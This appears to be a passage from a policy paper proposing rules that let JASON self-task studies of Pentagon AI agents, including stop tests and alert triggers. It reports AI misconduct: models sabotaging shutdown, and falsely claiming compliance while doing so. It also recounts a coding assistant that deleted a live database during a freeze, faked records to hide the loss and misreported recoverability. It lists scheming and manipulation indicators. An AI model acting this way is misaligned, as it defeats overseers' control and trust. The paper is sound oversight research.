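| Operators can't reliably stop many of the Pentagon's agents | The office that distributes them | Classified, with a copy to Congress | Long delays and embarrassment | Poor, with pressure to soften the finding |
| The Pentagon should stop using advanced agents | The public | Open | Much of the department's AI strategy | Hostile at the Pentagon, but perhaps better in Congress |

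These are guesses from a small number of cases, most of which had nothing to do with AI. A sponsor's reaction also depends on who is in office. A new under secretary might welcome a report that criticised AI agents his predecessor had bought.

Of the possible warnings, a cleared body is best placed to write the one about many of the Pentagon's agents, because few outsiders can see the evidence it depends on. The sponsor would also have strong reasons to resist it. A panel could make the warning harder to dismiss by first testing single agents and reporting the results privately to the commanders who use them. If six commands had already seen their agents fail the same stop test, the office that supplied the agents could not easily call the problem speculative, and the commands could confirm the failures if the office tried to bury the panel's report.

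## How could a self-tasking rule be written?

A workable rule would probably combine a small fund, a members' vote on how to use it, and a deadline for the sponsor to provide information, with a report to Congress if the sponsor refuses. Each of these would be weak alone, and even together they would leave a determined sponsor some ways to obstruct a study of its AI agents.

### Who sets the questions in existing proposals?

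The plan for JASON was an early proposal for a cleared body that chose its own questions. The physicist Keith Brueckner set up the group's steering committee with Murray Gell-Mann and Charles Townes. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), they did not want agencies to ask the group specific questions. Instead, officials would describe their concerns, and the members would decide what to investigate. This independence later caused friction with sponsors. A rule modeled on this plan would also let an agency keep its AI agents off the body's agenda by never mentioning them.

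Newer plans for AI tend to begin with the government's needs. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the president, suggested a body called ALRT that could respond to highly classified risks. Under NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), the Department of Commerce would lead the sponsoring agencies, perhaps including Defense or Energy. ALRT would draw on direction from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency. Having several sponsors would make it harder for one unwilling department to block a question, but most questions would still come from officials.

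Another plan would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the newest AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the argument that these centres have no stake in the result, because their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work. Those restrictions protect the centres from AI companies but make them more dependent on the agencies, so they don't provide the independence needed to study the Pentagon's own AI agents.

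The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also proposes a national centre for advanced AI, with loss of human control as one of the reasons for creating it. The federation thinks the government's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the money and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. A stronger centre could run tests that JASON can't, though someone would still have to decide which tests to run.

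The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) sets out a plan to bring outside experts into government quickly during an AI crisis. The plan would work well once officials had recognised the crisis. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) starts earlier, with reports of dangerous AI capabilities. Each kind of danger would have a lead agency, and a dedicated team would handle reports about models acting autonomously, so officials could no longer assume that the subject was someone else's job.

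The Carnegie Endowment (2024) came closer to self-tasking when it proposed that an international body led mainly by independent scientists assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Nobody would have to request each report, because the subject and timetable would be fixed in advance. But an international body would be unlikely to see American military secrets, so it could not replace a body whose members hold security clearances.

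### Five devices

A rule could borrow from several of these plans. The table shows what powers each of five devices would give a body like JASON and which reasons for a sponsor's silence each would overcome.

| Device | Power it gives members | Reason for silence it answers | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reserved share of study money | Paying for the work | The sponsor does not want the answer | Sponsors order fewer studies, so the share shrinks |
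| A members' vote to open a study | Choosing the question | The sponsor does not know of the risk | Members have no data, or most of them see no danger |
| A yearly letter on risks nobody has asked about | Choosing a subject and delivering a warning | The sponsor does not know, or thinks it is another office's job | The letter becomes a routine list |
| An alert when defined evidence appears | Choosing the question, and obtaining information if the rule requires it | The sponsor does not know, or thinks it is another office's job | The evidence never reaches the members |
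| A veto that must be reported to Congress | None directly, but it protects the others | The sponsor does not want the answer | The sponsor delays, or Congress does nothing |

Reserving a share of the group's funding would let members start work without first finding a buyer for it, much as the Pentagon's block of money did in 1966. But JASON is now paid by the study, so a percentage share would shrink whenever it sold fewer studies. In the spring of 2019, when the Pentagon offered to buy a single study, a 10 percent share would have covered only a tenth of the cost of another. A fixed minimum amount would be safer. *JASON Abides* (Federation of American Scientists, 2020) describes the overhead money that the House added for fiscal 2021, which is a partial precedent.

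A vote is easy to hold, but its effect depends on the threshold. If JASON has 40 members, a majority is 21. JASON's dismissive 2017 report suggests that a study of loss of control might not have won 21 votes in 2016. A threshold of ten would have let a worried minority open one, but it would also let any ten members open a study of a personal interest they share.

A self-tasking rule could provide for two votes. A quarter of the members could open a two-week review, and a majority would have to approve anything longer. According to HigherGov, JASON's contract covers "letter studies" as well as standard ones, so a short format may already exist.

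A yearly letter would cost even less. But advisers might list every risk they could think of, so that nobody could later accuse them of missing one. An official who receives 30 warnings can't act on them and may stop reading. Limiting the letter to two risks would help. For each risk, the members could name the system that worried them, an official who could act, and a test result that would show they were wrong. The letter would then be useful to someone who had never thought about the problem, although it wouldn't give the members access to any system.

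The idea of a veto that must be reported to Congress comes from the inspector-general law. It would help advisers more if the rule also covered delay, because otherwise a sponsor could block a request without vetoing it, by leaving it unanswered. The rule could treat 30 days without an answer as a veto. It should also let the body's chair notify Congress directly, so that the sponsor can't delay the notice.

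Even a clear legal duty may not be enough. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the Trump administration has refused outright to follow some congressional directions on defence. Congress then has to use its control of money, its oversight powers or impeachment. A committee is very unlikely to pursue impeachment over an unanswered request for computer logs, but it might withhold part of an office's budget until the logs arrive.

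### Which warning signs could outsiders see?

An alert works only if somebody can observe the evidence that triggers it. The seven indicators in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' February 2026 report are a useful starting point. The signs in the middle column below follow that report's descriptions, and the last column is a judgment about who would probably have the evidence.

| Indicator | Possible sign | Who could see it? |
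| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming: covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent records of reasoning | Mostly the developer |
| Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Different behaviour towards susceptible users | Whoever holds records from many users |
| Deception: creating false beliefs | Answers that differ between tests and real use | Someone with both sets of records |
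| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown or correction | Resisting a stop order or hiding errors | Anyone able to run a shutdown test |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected connections or requests for permissions | The people who run the network |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Good results in training, harmful ones in new settings | Anyone able to test the system in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Unlogged changes, or a gradual decline in truthfulness | The developer, or testers who repeat a test over time |

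Outsiders would have the most trouble with manipulation and scheming. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models learned to target vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A panel that checked 50 users chosen at random from such a population would have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of missing every vulnerable user. It would need to check about 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one. Scheming is also difficult because models do not always disclose their reasoning in the text that testers read.

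The best triggers are therefore actions that leave a record outside the model. Network logs, for example, can show that an agent opened an unauthorized connection, whatever explanation the agent gave. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that their working group considered occasional tests insufficient for the next generation of systems and wanted continuous monitoring after release. The advisory body's members work mostly in the summer, so the department would have to do the monitoring and send them any record that met the definition.

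The definition should apply to a particular system. By February 2026, all seven indicators had already appeared somewhere, in experiments or in ordinary use, so a rule triggered by any indicator in any system would have produced constant alerts from its first day.

The warning levels in the same report are also too loose to copy into law. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. It also wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat this as an isolated, quickly contained incident, but also as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming.

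Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' conditions for Level 4 include widespread incidents, concealment and harm, as well as three or more indicators in a single case. If any one condition is enough, the deleted database qualifies as a severe warning. If all are required, the alert comes only after incidents have become widespread, and they warn that systems at Level 4 may already be in use at scale. They designed the levels to help people communicate about risk, so this is a fault only if someone uses them as a legal trigger.

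A narrower trigger might be an AI agent on a Pentagon network acting more than ten minutes after its operator withdrew its authority, or using a password that nobody had given it. This would miss manipulation and most scheming, but two people reading the same log would usually agree on whether it had happened, without having to decide what the agent "wanted".

### A rule that Congress could add to section 222

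The devices would fit into a short addition to JASON's existing law. One version might read:

> (1) JASON's members may open one study a year that no agency has requested. A quarter of the members may open a two-week review, and a majority may extend it into a full study.
>
> (2) The Secretary shall, within 30 days of the chair's request, provide the information and test access that the study needs or explain a refusal in writing. If the Secretary refuses or does not reply, the chair shall inform the armed services committees within seven days.
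>
> (3) The Secretary shall send the members, within 14 days, the record of any AI agent that acted more than ten minutes after its operator withdrew its authority, or that used a credential nobody had given it.
>
> (4) The members shall send their report to the Secretary and the armed services committees on the same day. The Secretary shall reply in writing within 30 days.
>
> (5) If the members open no study, they shall explain why in a yearly letter that names up to two risks nobody has asked them to examine.
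>
> (6) The Secretary shall spend at least $1 million a year on these studies. Unspent money shall remain available for a second year.

The numbers are illustrative, and the last paragraph would also need an appropriation. The classified parts of a report would go to the committees through secure channels. The sponsor keeps a veto by design, since the members can't test a military network against the department's will.

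### From a vote to an official reply

Suppose a military supply command has 30 AI agents that order parts and move files on its network. No one has reported a fault. A few JASON members want to know whether the agents would keep acting after an operator withdrew their authority, but nobody has asked JASON to find out.

The members have some reason to worry. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran experiments in which a computer was due to shut down while a model was still working on a task. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it for some models. Several accounts of US government AI also raise the possibility of models resisting shutdown. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), for example,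 warns that a misaligned model could "resist user's attempts to disengage or deactivate the model".

None of this gives a failure rate for the supply agents, because they run on different models and the command may have given them different instructions. Twelve members vote for a review, which finds no published test on a comparable network. A majority then votes for a full study.

| Illustrative date | Step |
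| --- | --- |
| 1 April | A quarter of the members open the review |
| 15 April | A majority votes for a full study, and the chair requests logs and a test network |
| 15 May | The department provides them or refuses; silence counts as refusal |
| 22 May | The chair informs the committees of any refusal |
| 15 June to 31 July | Engineers run the tests and members analyse the results |
| 31 August | The secretary and the committees receive the report |
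| 30 September | The secretary's written reply is due |

The members first have to define "withdraws authority". In their test, the operator cancels the task and revokes the agent's passwords at the same moment. An agent might continue for a mundane reason, such as a second computer that accepts the old password for a few more minutes. To distinguish this from a problem with the AI, the engineers give an ordinary program the same task and passwords. If both continue for eight minutes, the network is slow to cancel passwords. If the program stops after eight minutes but the agent is still active after 40, using another account, the agent is doing something the program can't.

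The engineers run the agent 300 times on an isolated copy of the network and withdraw its authority at a different point each time. They rely on network logs because some models that Palisade tested wrote that they had complied while also describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown.

If all 300 runs are clean, the members can be fairly confident that the failure rate under these conditions is below 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). This calculation doesn't cover an agent that recognises the test and behaves differently on the live network. The members would have to say so in the report, and could compare the test logs with a sample from real use.

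Now suppose the agent switches to another account in six runs, or 2%. If the command's operators withdraw authority ten times a day, that rate means about one failure every five days. An official could respond immediately by removing the agents' access to other accounts and repeating the test. *Assurance of Frontier AI* also recommends that the Pentagon write acceptable failure rates into its agreements for prototypes. The command could then refuse to buy the full version of an agent that failed too often.

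The test doesn't show whether an operator would notice a problem, because the engineers always know when to withdraw authority. A tired operator watching ten agents may never notice that one has gone wrong. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point about targeting systems when she told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (2026) reported. The advisory body's members could add a second test in which real operators supervise several agents, one of which starts ordering the wrong part, and measure how long the operators take to stop it.

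The secretary would probably ask someone else to draft the reply, and it isn't obvious who that should be. One candidate is the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division. But according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), GAO found that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The division now answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also awards JASON's contract. The same under secretary could therefore pay for the study, decide on the request for logs and write the reply.

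The commander who uses the agents should also sign the reply, because she can say whether her operators can tolerate a 2% failure rate.

### What would a study cost?

A rough estimate can start from HigherGov's record of JASON's contract. It lists $46.0 million in obligations, or money the government had legally committed, from the end of February 2021 to March 2026. Over about five years, that is:

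$46.0 million ÷ 5 = $9.2 million a year

A 10 percent reserve would be about $920,000 a year. The average cost of a study depends on how many JASON does each year, and there is no reliable public figure for that. Finkbeiner counts five to ten sponsors, so 10 to 20 studies is a plausible assumption.

| Assumed studies a year | Average cost of one study | Studies a 10 percent reserve would buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
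| 10 | $920,000 | 1 |
| 15 | $613,000 | 1.5 |
| 20 | $460,000 | 2 |

The last column is less informative than it looks, because a tenth of the money always buys a tenth of the studies at the average price. If JASON does 15 studies a year, the reserve buys one and a half, even if the $46.0 million total is badly wrong.

The average price is probably too high an estimate for an extra study, because the contract also pays for meetings, travel and security. The order for programme support that began in March 2026 is worth up to $7.0 million for one year, according to HigherGov. If support had cost that much every year, only $2.2 million would have been left for studies, or about $147,000 for each of 15 studies. At that price, a $920,000 reserve spent only on studies could buy about six. But if Congress reserved 10 percent of the study money alone, the members would get $220,000, which is again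 enough for about one and a half studies.

The $7.0 million also probably doesn't all go on management. HigherGov estimates that the order supports the equivalent of 38 full-time workers, which is a large staff for arranging the meetings of a few dozen scientists, so some of the money may pay for the studies themselves. If JASON does 15 studies a year, an extra one probably costs between $147,000 and $613,000, and a short letter study should cost much less than a long one.

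The supply-agent study would cost more than a typical paper study because of the tests. Four engineers for three months, at an assumed $25,000 each a month, would add $300,000 to the average of $613,000, for a total of $913,000. The reserve of $1 million a year would then pay for one properly tested question and leave little for anything else.

### Objections to the rule

Some members would use the vote to pursue their own enthusiasms, as Weinberg and his co-authors arguably did in 1966. To limit this bias, members could write down in advance which result would prove them wrong. For the supply agents, that result might be 300 clean runs and no sign of failures in the live logs. Members could also add someone who voted against the study to the study team.

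These precautions wouldn't remove the bias, but the rule would limit its effect. If JASON does 15 studies a year, its members would choose one and sponsors would still choose the other 14. Officials have enthusiasms too, as the hafnium bomb showed, and spend far more money on them.

Repeated false alarms would be more damaging, because officials who had heard several might ignore a real one. Even a good test can produce many false alarms when real faults are rare. If, for example, five of every hundred Pentagon agents would evade a stop order, a test that catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones would flag about 14 of every hundred, and nine or ten of those alarms would be false.

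If the members retested the flagged agents with a different test of the same accuracy, and the two tests made unrelated mistakes, they would be left with about four real faults and one false alarm. They would miss about one faulty agent. That is probably a reasonable tradeoff for a report to Congress, but a commander about to put an agent on a live network might prefer more false alarms to missing a faulty agent. The members should also report the studies that find nothing wrong, so that officials don't hear from them only when there is bad news.

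The hardest objection to answer is that sponsors might tell JASON's members less. JASON depends on frank briefings, and a programme manager who knows that a remark in June could lead to an unrequested study the following April may be less frank. JASON's ordinary work would then suffer too. If that happened across all its studies, the government could lose more than it gained from one extra report a year.

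Congress could reduce the risk by separating the two kinds of work. The members would have to make a new request before using anything they had learned in a sponsor's study. The sponsor could also see a draft two weeks before Congress did, to correct factual mistakes but not to change the findings. These limits would make officials a little safer, but they would slow the members down.

Neither limit helps when the members don't know what to ask for. They can't request the log of an agent they have never heard of, and a manager who wants to avoid a study has a reason not to mention the agent. The duty to send them records of agents that act without authority would cover some of these cases, if someone was monitoring the network and willing to send the record.

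Finally, the members might never use the power. This seems a real possibility, because official bodies easily fall idle even when nobody is trying to stop them. Military Times reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that officials told GAO other priorities had got in the way. It also reported that the department's inspector general found, in a review released in May 2026, that a Pentagon committee on civilian harm had stopped meeting.

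JASON's members are busy too, and they might rush out a weak study to avoid losing the fund if it expired every September. The draft rule therefore gives them a second year. The rule doesn't force them to study anything, but if they choose not to, they have to write the letter, and its readers in Congress can ask why they left AI out.
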